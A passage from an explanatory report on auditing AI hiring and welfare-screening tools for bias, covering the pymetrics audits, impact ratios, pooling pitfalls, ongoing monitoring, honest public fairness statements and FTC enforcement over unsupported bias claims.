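Deployers should disclose what they use the model for, whether they have modified it, how it personalises its answers, and which social groups its users belong to. They could share sensitive details with auditors only. Deployers should also test the system before and after launch, on real and artificial data, using internal and external testers, because no single test covers everything.

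Employers often use a CV tool that a software company has built on another company's model. The software company counts as a deployer in Raman and colleagues' scheme, but to the employer it is the vendor. The employer should ask the software company for tests of the finished tool, because the model's system card does not cover that tool.

The obvious objection is that this leaves much of the testing to the organisations least able to do it. Raman and colleagues answer that regulators should scale the requirements to a company's size and the possible harm. That helps small employers but does not produce the missing evidence. Vendors could produce some of it fairly easily. Gao and colleagues' race test used 48,048 one-word answers per model, and a vendor could run something similar for every release. A vendor that does not know all the uses of its model has good reason not to certify it as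 fair, but it should still test a use as common as hiring, especially if it markets the model to recruiters.

### What a deployer can take from a system card

An employer can repeat facts from the card if it names the vendor as their source and gives the model version and the date, but it cannot present them as claims about its own tool.

| In the card | What the employer may write | What needs a test of its own tool |
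|---|---|---|
| The model took BBQ | "The vendor tested this version for stereotypes in question answering" | "We tested our CV tool for bias" |
| A low BBQ bias score | The score, with a note that BBQ does not test hiring | "The tool treats men and women alike" |
| Results similar to an older model's | The comparison, with the older model's results | "The tool has little bias" |
| A test of political even-handedness | Usually nothing, since it has no bearing on applicants | "The tool is neutral" |

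To make the claims in the last column, the employer could start with a paired test that uses its real prompt, job description and cut-off. If 6% of pairs split, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo, the employer would need about 560 pairs to measure the gap to within 2 percentage points, and about 2,200 to measure it to within 1. A selective tool may split more pairs and so need a larger test. To estimate selection rates, the employer would also have to score past applications.

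The employer could then publish a statement like this: "In November we changed only the names on 600 past applications for sales jobs. The tool recommended 31% of the applications when they had a man's name and 30% when they had a woman's." Applicants can learn more from this statement than from the vendor's BBQ score, provided the employer also publishes the margin of error and still uses the same model and prompt.

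## Checking whether the result holds once the system is in use

A pre-deployment audit shows how a tool treated the people in a test, and the employer expects future applicants to fare about the same. Outsiders can rarely check whether they do, because that requires both the audit and the records of real applicants. Both have been available for the hiring vendor pymetrics. Academics audited its fairness testing in 2020, and the company passed. A second team later obtained the company's recommendations on about 4.2 million applications and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions with enough data to test.

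### The audit before deployment

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how pymetrics built its game-based models and tested each one for bias before release:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's successful staff play the games. A data scientist trains a model to tell them apart from a sample of other players.
2. The model scores a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who stated their sex and race, with the racial groups in equal proportions.
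3. The data scientist calculates impact ratios at two cut-offs, usually the 50th and 70th percentiles. If any ratio is below 0.8, the data scientist has to find another model, and if none passes, pymetrics releases none.

In the code audit that Brookings described, four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined seven models to check whether pymetrics really worked this way. The company had picked five of them at random, and one came with its full data. The auditors did not reveal in advance which tests they would run.

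The auditors found that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that no model used race or sex as an input. They also tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on an employer's staff. Every attempt failed, because every path through the code led to the bias test. But the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

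Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* sets the price of the work at $104,465. The money went to the university, and the auditors say it all arrived before they delivered their findings. pymetrics could review drafts for 30 days and have proprietary information removed, but it could not edit the results or block publication. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

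The agreed scope limited the audit more than the funding did. The auditors had promised not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also left out the company's yearly "back-testing", in which it recalculates the ratios for the people who actually applied.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues conclude in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". This was true of the bias group, but the auditors warned in their paper that the group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, and that they could not directly audit whether it did.

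### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues had records of 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, as reported earlier, but 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction for multiple tests.

Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, or about 40,000. If the models had recommended these applications at the rate of the most selected group in each position, they would have recommended 11,513 more. That implies an average gap in recommendation rates of 29 percentage points. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions partly because a gap is easier to confirm in a position with many applicants.

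Black women fared worse on this measure, with 43.8% of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact against them. Some of the increase may come from using the highest of eight rates for comparison instead of the highest of four, since the highest of eight tends to be more extreme. Still, the 2020 auditors had agreed not to look for this kind of result.

The study's main limits are these:

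- About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied. The researchers expect their counts to be too low as a result, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction.
- They treated "not recommended" as a rejection. They think this is usually accurate, but they never saw the employers' decisions.
- They could not test whether the models picked good employees, so they cannot tell whether an employer could justify a low ratio in court.
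- The applicants came from many countries, and the most common city was London. The researchers applied an American rule to positions that American law may not cover.

Stanford HAI's publicity for the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions, but 26% is the share of their applications, and the share of applicants was 30.7%. It also goes further than the study by saying that the tools "increase racial bias", which would require a comparison with hiring without them. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*), "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

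### Rejection by every employer

The records also let the researchers follow applicants from one employer to another, which an audit of a single employer cannot do. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can count against someone several times. In addition, 42 models served more than one employer.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if four positions had each rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% would have failed at all four (0.418⁴). The observed rejections also exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

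Shared models are a plausible cause, but someone poorly suited to a type of work could also be rejected by four unconnected employers who all judged carefully. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies produced about as many cases of total rejection as independent decisions would. But those applications were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations without a measure of applicants' ability.

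At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. The people who failed everywhere they applied had applied to only a few positions, and models for other positions would have recommended them.

### How both studies can be right

The 2020 auditors checked whether each model passed on the bias group, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to the people who applied. A model can pass the first test and fail the second even if its code hasn't changed.

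For example, a model might recommend 70% of the players who take risks in a balloon-popping game and 30% of the cautious ones. In the bias group, half of group A and half of group B are risk-takers, so the model recommends 50% of each and the impact ratio is 1. Among applicants for one finance job, 80% of group A are risk-takers but 40% of group B are. The model recommends 62% of A and 46% of B for that job, and the impact ratio is 0.74.

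Seven models are also too few to rule out a problem of this size. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact, a random sample of seven has a 46% chance (0.894⁷) of containing none, so the auditors could have calculated the ratios for real applicants in all seven and still found no adverse impact.

Back-testing was meant to catch what the bias group missed. pymetrics (2023) promised "frequent checks" on real applicants after deployment, and according to Wilson and colleagues, the company said it would withdraw and replace any model that failed. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how many of the affected models pymetrics replaced, so their results do not prove that it broke this promise. But the promise would have been hard to keep, because employers could stop pymetrics from asking applicants about race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions lacked enough data to compare Black applicants with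 others. Nobody could have back-tested those positions properly unless employers supplied their own records.

### Two biased jobs with a perfect average

Pooling explains why published audits of pymetrics looked better than the results for individual positions. Here are two invented jobs that use the same vendor:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (group A) |
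| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap is statistically significant, but the pooled ratio is perfect. The pooled ratio therefore doesn't reflect the disadvantage that group B applicants face in finance.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from both groups and the finance firm selects 30% from both. If 150 people from group A apply to the warehouse and 50 to the finance firm, while 50 from group B apply to the warehouse and 150 to the finance firm, the pooled selection rates are 52.5% for group A and 37.5% for group B, a ratio of 0.71.

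BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), posted on Paramount's website, covers all the pymetrics models that employers with a presence in New York used in 2022. It reports an impact ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants and an overall "PASS". Because it combines all the models into one set of tables, a reader cannot tell whether any single job, at Paramount or elsewhere, had a ratio of 0.6. It also leaves out 200,486 applicants whose sex and race were unknown.

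pymetrics ran the tests itself and BABL AI reviewed them, but the review missed a basic inconsistency. The table by sex lists 197,821 men, while the men in the table by sex and race add up to 237,416. Someone probably swapped the labels for men and women.

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate ratios for each position. They note that New York's worked example appears to merge data from several employers, so an auditor who follows it can comply with Local Law 144 and still miss the problem.

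### What else can change the result

An audit's result can change as soon as the employer changes the cut-off score. pymetrics let clients choose their own thresholds. In the one model for which the 2020 auditors had full data, the ratios stayed above 0.8 for cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but that is weak evidence about a client that advances only the top 5%. Bommasani and colleagues used a single cut-off, a score of 0.5, so they did not measure the effect of stricter ones either.

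Recruiters make further decisions after the tool scores candidates, and small gaps at each stage multiply. If women's ratio is 0.90 at the screening stage, 0.85 among those screened in who get an interview, and 0.90 among those interviewed who get an offer, their ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.69. The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it.

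Vendors also update their models. A new version may select the same shares of men and women as the old one but choose different people, or treat applicants for one job differently while the average across jobs stays the same. An employer that pays for access to a language model may not notice the change unless the vendor announces it.

### An employment agency audited from end to end

At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, much of the selection happens outside the software. Employers send in vacancies, an agency analyst turns each one into search terms, the TalentClue platform returns matching candidates, and the analyst chooses whom to shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined seven stages of this process using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

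Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. The shortlists looked less equal once the audit separated the vacancies by hours and pay:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
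| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |

Women were therefore at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

People over 55 did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Perhaps they never registered, or analysts filtered them out, or someone removed them when preparing the data. An impact ratio would not have revealed their absence in any of these cases, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

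The audit cannot establish who or what caused the gaps. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's sex. TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks candidates. Its search form lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters they used. The agency also did not systematically collect results after sending employers a shortlist, so the reassuring figure for hires is one of the less reliable ones.

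The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate roughly halved over the same period, from 18% to 9%, and Galdón-Clavell cautions that this may explain the improvement. It can explain only part of it, because if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, halving both rates would have reduced the gap to only about 3.3 points. Still, an audit in 2017 would have found a much larger gap than one in 2022, with no documented change to the model in between.

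Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers need to evaluate their systems continuously, possibly with tools and analysis from independent firms. Eticas, whose methods the audit used, would benefit from such a requirement. The figures still support the argument, at least for a system whose users and applicants change this much.

### A pilot that stopped a launch

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model on real cases before committing to it. The city wanted the model to identify welfare applications that might be fraudulent. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on municipal records, including addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims.

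Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes a model that the city revised after tests during development revealed bias. In a pilot on live applications, the revised model still showed some biases, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The account comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. MIT Technology Review reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

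In a system like this, the harm comes from being selected. If a model flags 12% of women and 9% of men for investigation, women are a third more likely to be flagged, but their impact ratio for not being flagged is 0.97, which looks close to parity.

Smart Check failed, but the pilot showed that the system was unfair before the city used it on everyone who applied. If the city had relied on the development tests of the revised model, it could have published an honest account of how it had found and addressed bias, and still have deployed an unfair system. However, a live pilot exposes real people to the model's errors. A silent pilot, in which staff never see the scores, would avoid that, but it would not show how investigators respond to a high score.

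### A monitoring procedure

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. According to Galdón-Clavell, an agreement in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The provider is usually the vendor, but the employer holds much of the data, so their contract should specify who sends what to whom, and how often.

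**What to log.** For every application, the employer should record:

- the date, the job, the model version and, for a language model, the exact prompt;
- the score, the cut-off in force that day and the tool's recommendation;
- any search terms or filters that staff used;
- what the recruiter decided, and whether the applicant got an interview and an offer;
- the applicant's sex, race and age band if given, stored where recruiters cannot see them;
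- whether the applicant dropped out, asked for an accommodation or complained.

Keeping the score as well as the recommendation lets the employer recalculate every ratio for a different cut-off without waiting for new applicants.

How often to retest depends more on the number of applicants than on how much time has passed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true impact ratio of 0.8 with the usual significance test, an employer needs about 390 people in each group if the tool selects half of the more successful group, and about 3,200 if it selects only a tenth. Few jobs attract that many applicants. Even the average pymetrics position had fewer than 90 applications from people who reported being Black, over the whole period.

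Testing every month does not solve this, and at the usual 5% threshold, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A better plan is to check the counts monthly for obvious faults, run the formal test whenever the groups reach a size fixed in advance, and commission a full audit at least once a year. Small employers will have to combine similar jobs or several years of data, but they should look at each job separately first because pooling can hide differences between jobs.

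When there are too few new applications, the employer can score the same 500 past applications with each new version of the system and compare the results. If both versions select 250 people but 60 decisions have changed, the employer can look up whose decisions those were. The employer needs to add recent applications every year or so, or the set will stop resembling the applications people now submit.

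**What should trigger action.** The employer should agree on the triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

| Event | Immediate response | When to commission a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or prompt | Score the saved applications again | If more decisions change than the agreed limit, or a ratio falls below 0.8 |
| A new cut-off | Recalculate the ratios from logged scores | If any ratio falls below 0.8 |
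| A new type of job or a new country | Run a silent pilot | Always |
| A clear change in who applies | Compare the new applicants with those in the last audit | If the audit no longer covers similar people |
| A ratio below 0.8 in one job, statistically significant | Stop automatic rejections for that job | Always |
| A ratio below 0.8 in one job, too few people to be sure | Have recruiters read the rejected applications | If the gap persists at the agreed sample size |
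| Many more applicants with unknown sex or race | Find out why, and calculate the bounds | If the bounds no longer support the published result |

Any of these events may also mean correcting the published statement.

To find out whether the tool rejects people who could do the job, an employer needs more than ratios. In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. An employer that has rejected 400 men and 400 women could interview 40 randomly chosen from each group, without telling the interviewers which candidates the tool had turned down. If 6 of the men and 12 of the women prove suitable, the tool may have missed about 60 capable men and 120 capable women. With samples this small, the difference could still be chance, so the employer would need to repeat the exercise before drawing a conclusion.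 Each round takes 80 interviews, but some of the people interviewed will be worth hiring.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the results. BABL AI requires a company to name the person or committee accountable for the risk of disparate impact, and to show that they can influence changes to the product. At an employer, their authority should include switching the tool off while applications are still coming in.

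## Writing the public statement and keeping it true

An employer's careers page may have room for only a paragraph about an audit report that can fill many pages. The writer has to leave out most of the report, and one omission can make an accurate number misleading.

In the earlier example, 100 applicants left the question about race blank. Suppose the employer had 900 applications for sales jobs from 2025 and ran its new CV tool on them in March 2026, before launch. The tool recommended 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, so B's impact ratio was 0.90. Depending on which groups the other 100 belonged to, the ratio for all 900 could have been anywhere from 0.66 to 1.20.

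### What a fairness claim has to include

| What to state | In this example | What readers may assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The CV tool, version 3.2 | The result applies to whatever version is now in use |
| Use tested | Shortlisting for sales jobs, at a cut-off of 70 out of 100 | The result applies to every job and cut-off |
| Data source and dates | Applications from 2025, scored in March 2026 | The tool had already assessed real applicants |
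| Groups | Racial groups A and B | The auditor also compared men with women |
| Measure | B's selection rate divided by A's | The tool is equally accurate for both groups |
| Result with uncertainty | 0.90 (45% against 50%), with bounds of 0.66 to 1.20 | The ratio is exactly 0.90 |
| People left out | 100 who gave no race, of whom the tool recommended 45 | The auditor counted everyone |
| Auditor and payer | An outside firm, paid by the employer, using the employer's records | A regulator checked the tool |
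| What was not tested | Sex, age, disability, recruiters' decisions and later job performance | The auditor tested all of these and found nothing |

The bounds cover only the uncertainty from the 100 blank answers. Chance would add uncertainty even if everybody had answered. For the 800 applicants who answered, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.76 to 1.07. Allowing for both the blank answers and chance widens the range to roughly 0.55 to 1.38. An employer that wants to predict how future applicants will fare should use the widest range, because next year's applicants will be different people.

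Few applicants will read nine rows, so the employer can put two or three sentences at the top of the page and link to the rest. Those sentences should include any fact that would change a reader's conclusion. Here they should mention the blank answers, because a reader who didn't know about them would take 0.90 as comfortably above four-fifths.

### Three overclaims and what to write instead

The audit does not support the statement "Our tool is free of bias," because it compared two groups on one measure and the data are compatible with a ratio well below 0.8. The employer could write: "We tested the tool on 900 past applications for sales jobs. Among people who told us their race, it recommended 45% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.90. Because 100 people did not tell us their race, the ratio could be as low as 0.66 or as high as 1.20. We cannot rule out a substantial disadvantage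 for group B."

The statement "We found no evidence of adverse impact" would still mislead readers, who would probably assume that the employer had enough data to find a problem.

**"Our tool passed an independent audit."** A tool cannot pass an audit that has no pass mark, and readers cannot judge independence without knowing who paid. A better version is: "In March 2026 we paid an outside firm to compare how often version 3.2 recommended applicants from groups A and B. We supplied the records. The firm did not examine the software or check whether the tool picks good salespeople." The published statement should also name the firm and link to its report.

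If the employer and the auditor had agreed beforehand to use the four-fifths rule, the employer could add that 0.90 was above that threshold, as long as it also gave the bounds.

This audit does not support the claim "Our tool complies with the law," even for New York alone, because it covered only race. Local Law 144 also requires results by sex and by sex and race combined. The employer can accurately say, "Our March audit did not cover everything New York City requires. We will not use the tool for jobs there until an auditor has completed the missing parts and we have published the results." Once that is done, the employer can list the duties it has met, such as posting the summary and notifying candidates. It should add that the law sets no minimum ratio.

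### Liability for unsupported claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought a case over a claim almost identical to the first overclaim. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, which its parent company built into home security products. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision advertised the software between late 2018 and early 2024 as having "zero gender or racial bias" and attributed this to training on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and had created variants of those images.

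In 2019, 2022 and 2023, IntelliVision had also submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that tests facial recognition. The published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The company therefore had several opportunities to correct its website while the claims were still online.

The proposed settlement, set out in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, bars IntelliVision from claiming a "lack of bias" unless, at the time of the claim, it has competent and reliable testing to support it. The company must document the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number of people in the images, and any demographic information it collected. For five years after it last publishes a claim, it must also keep any evidence that contradicts that claim. The settlement imposed no fine, and IntelliVision neither admitted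 nor denied the allegations. The FTC voted 5-0 to approve the final order, which Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* dates to 13 January 2025.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) suggests that companies should define "bias" when they use the word in public statements. Ferguson declined to treat unequal error rates as the definition of bias, because the definition is open to philosophical and political dispute. But IntelliVision had not said which definition it meant, so in his view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives. Its software did not have equal rates.

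If an employer calls its hiring tool "unbiased", an applicant could reasonably take that to mean equal selection rates, equal error rates or both. A useful tool often cannot achieve both, so an employer that leaves the word undefined may be making a claim that no test could support.

The case applies more directly to vendors than to employers, because it concerned advertising to customers, and an employer's careers page does not sell the tool. Ferguson's interpretation also comes from a settlement, so no court has ruled on it.

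Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and the agency still pursues false claims about AI. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes several later cases, none of which concerned a claim about bias:

- Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as suitable for ordinary users, but according to the FTC, the company had trained it mainly to classify academic writing. The FTC ordered the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness at the time it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.
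- Air AI agreed to an $18 million judgment over claims about earnings, refunds and the performance of its products.
- Cox Media Group and two other firms advertised a service that supposedly used AI to target ads based on people's conversations. The FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders for them to pay $930,000 in total.

Workado's evidence from academic writing did not support its claim about blog posts. Employers could easily make a similar mistake by citing an audit of sales applicants as evidence for a claim about nurses.

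The FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). A racial gap alone is therefore unlikely to lead to an FTC case, but a company could still face one for falsely denying the gap.

Describing efforts to reduce bias may now carry some risk too. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that under a policy the FTC proposed on 1 July, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could be deceiving consumers. DiResta explains that a company could reduce this risk with a clear and prominent disclosure, but not one buried in its terms of service. The proposal concerns chatbots, and whether the FTC would apply it to hiring tools is unclear. Still, it gives vendors another reason to say openly when they have adjusted a model to narrow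 a gap between groups.

### What vendors tell government buyers

A vendor can avoid false claims by making claims too vague to check. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied how much evidence vendors provide when American public agencies ask about their AI products. The agencies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public-sector members. The coalition's "FactSheet" has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, on topics such as training data, performance and bias.

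Two researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 FactSheets got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, and one vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". 21 FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure but gave no number. None of the reported results came from a public dataset, so a buyer could not have repeated the test.

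Kuehnert and colleagues did not separate fairness tests from other tests in these scores. But a vendor that gives no performance results is unlikely to have given any by sex or race, so probably no more than 18 of the 39 FactSheets contained such results. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer cannot tell from this who the reviewers are, or whether they narrow or widen gaps between groups.

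Vendors gave several reasons for holding back. They feared competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Some treated the FactSheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it.

The answers alone were of little use to buyers. An agency cannot use a claim of "high accuracy" to choose between two products if neither vendor explains how it measured accuracy. Agencies could rely on certificates for data security, but there was no comparable certificate for bias. The FactSheets were more useful for starting a conversation, because agencies could see from a vague answer what to ask next. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that agencies combine them with independent audits, pilots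 or their own tests.

The vendors in the study had volunteered to disclose information, so other vendors may disclose even less. The researchers were volunteers in the coalition and recruited some interviewees through existing contacts.

The format of the questions probably contributes to the problem. A vendor can fill an open text box with reassuring sentences, but an empty cell in a table is harder to disguise. A buyer could ask for a table showing how many people from each group the tool assessed and selected, which version of the tool was used, and over what period. If the vendor cannot answer, the buyer at least learns this before signing a contract.

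### Whether job seekers find and use audits

Job applicants are in a weaker position than government buyers because they can rarely question the vendor. The students in *Null Compliance* clicked through an average of 17 pages per employer looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. Employers had put the documents in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs. Of the documents that students thought might be audits, 31% were audits and 20% were notices about automated tools. Students could easily mistake privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits for the documents they were looking for.

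The researchers examined 13 distinct audit reports and judged that none explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were below the 2% threshold, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

The students had training, so real applicants would probably find even less. The study did not measure whether reading an audit changes anyone's decision. Audits may seldom do so, because someone who needs a job has little use for a ratio of 0.75 if the alternative is an employer that publishes no ratio for its human recruiters. No law requires employers to disclose how biased their human reviewers are.

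Statements can also have unintended effects. The researchers cite an earlier study in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. An employer could show its draft to a dozen people outside the company and ask what they think it means. If several conclude that the tool treats everyone equally, the draft needs rewriting, even if every sentence is true.

Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of the organisations behind it, argues that laws like New York's give consumers work they probably won't do. Regulators, journalists and researchers are more likely to read the statement. They will want to recalculate the ratios and compare them with other employers', so the employer should publish the counts in a downloadable file.

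### Version histories, archives and registers

A statement that was true in May may be false in September if the vendor has updated the tool. The employer can deal with this by keeping a dated list of changes on the same page:

- *2 May 2026.* First published, with the March results for version 3.2.
- *14 September 2026.* The vendor replaced version 3.2 with version 3.3. The March results do not apply to it, and we are scoring the same 900 applications again.
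- *5 October 2026.* Added the results for version 3.3. The March results are still available below.

Such a list is only useful if the old versions stay online. The UK government's page for *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) has a public update history, but the entry for 8 May 2025 reads only "Guidance for public sector bodies updated". Readers can compare the old and new wording on an outside website that saves copies of government pages. That change was harmless, but an employer could use an equally vague entry to hide the removal of a low ratio.

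Outsiders sometimes have to preserve published audits. Before the *Null Compliance* study began, one employer in New York took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The researchers could still read it because others had archived it. They never learned why it was removed, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

The central register that the researchers recommend would make such removals easier to notice. Consumer Reports points out that if employers had to file their audits in a consistent format, regulators could also check the audits' quality and see whether the same tool produced low ratios at several employers.

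The UK already has a central register of algorithmic tools used by public bodies. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), central government departments must publish a record of each tool within its scope. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to do the same. The guidance allows exemptions if publication could, for example, endanger people, hamper law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people game the system. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 36 records were published over the preceding months, 26 of them from central departments and their associated bodies.

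The number of records is a poor guide to how much bias testing the government has done. One record describes the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts, where selection rates by race would not apply. Another describes a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. To find out whether a department has tested a tool that affects people, a reader has to open the tool's record and look for the groups, the counts and the result.

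The register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, stores each record's publication date and "ATRS version", which is the version of the reporting standard, though a hurried reader could mistake it for the version of the tool. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the government was considering recommendations for an update in 2026. A field for the tool version the department tested, with results by group, would help readers who want evidence about fairness.

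New York requires a bias test but has no register. The UK's register does not cover private employers, so a British company that screens applicants with a CV tool has no official place to file its audit, even voluntarily.

### Does publication discourage honest testing?

Employers have a reason to avoid finding problems that they would have to publish. Suppose an employer believes that publishing a ratio of 0.70 would raise its chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit by five percentage points, an expected cost of $500,000. The fine for withholding the audit could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but if the city catches only one such employer in ten, the expected fine is about $55,000, much less than the expected cost of publishing. The employer could also commission a superficial test that is unlikely to find anything.

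*Null Compliance* cites economic work in which companies report on themselves only when that costs less than withholding the information. It also notes that no federal body had issued guidance on a "safe harbour", a rule that would protect employers from liability for such reporting. Supporters of such a rule could argue that rejected applicants gain nothing from evidence that employers never create, and that with protection, more employers might test thoroughly, publish poor results and fix the tool.

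There are strong objections to a safe harbour. A woman rejected by a tool with a ratio of 0.70 could lose her best evidence, even though publishing the ratio does not reduce the harm to her. Employers might also use a worthless audit to gain protection. A carelessly drafted safe harbour would have rewarded the New York audit that used random scores. And New York City could not protect employers from federal discrimination law, which only Congress can change.

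Publishing an audit may also be less legally risky than supporters of a safe harbour suggest. In an American lawsuit, applicants can usually demand relevant documents, which may include an unpublished audit unless legal privilege protects it. Withholding an audit from the public therefore mainly makes applicants less likely to suspect discrimination and sue.

The benefit of a safe harbour depends on how many employers would test more honestly if they had one. The New York clients who paid for audits and then withheld them show that some employers avoid publication, but not how many avoid testing or whether protection would change their minds. Better enforcement would also weaken the financial reason to withhold audits. If the city caught nine in ten employers that withheld them, the expected fine would rise to about $493,000, nearly as much as the expected cost of publishing.

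A narrower rule could stop courts from treating publication as an admission of discrimination, while leaving the employer liable for its decisions and letting applicants obtain the underlying records. It could apply only to audits that meet a fixed standard, and only if the employer acts on a low ratio by a deadline. This rule would answer most of the objections but reassure employers less, because rejected applicants could still see from the published table which employer to sue. A cautious lawyer might still advise against posting it.
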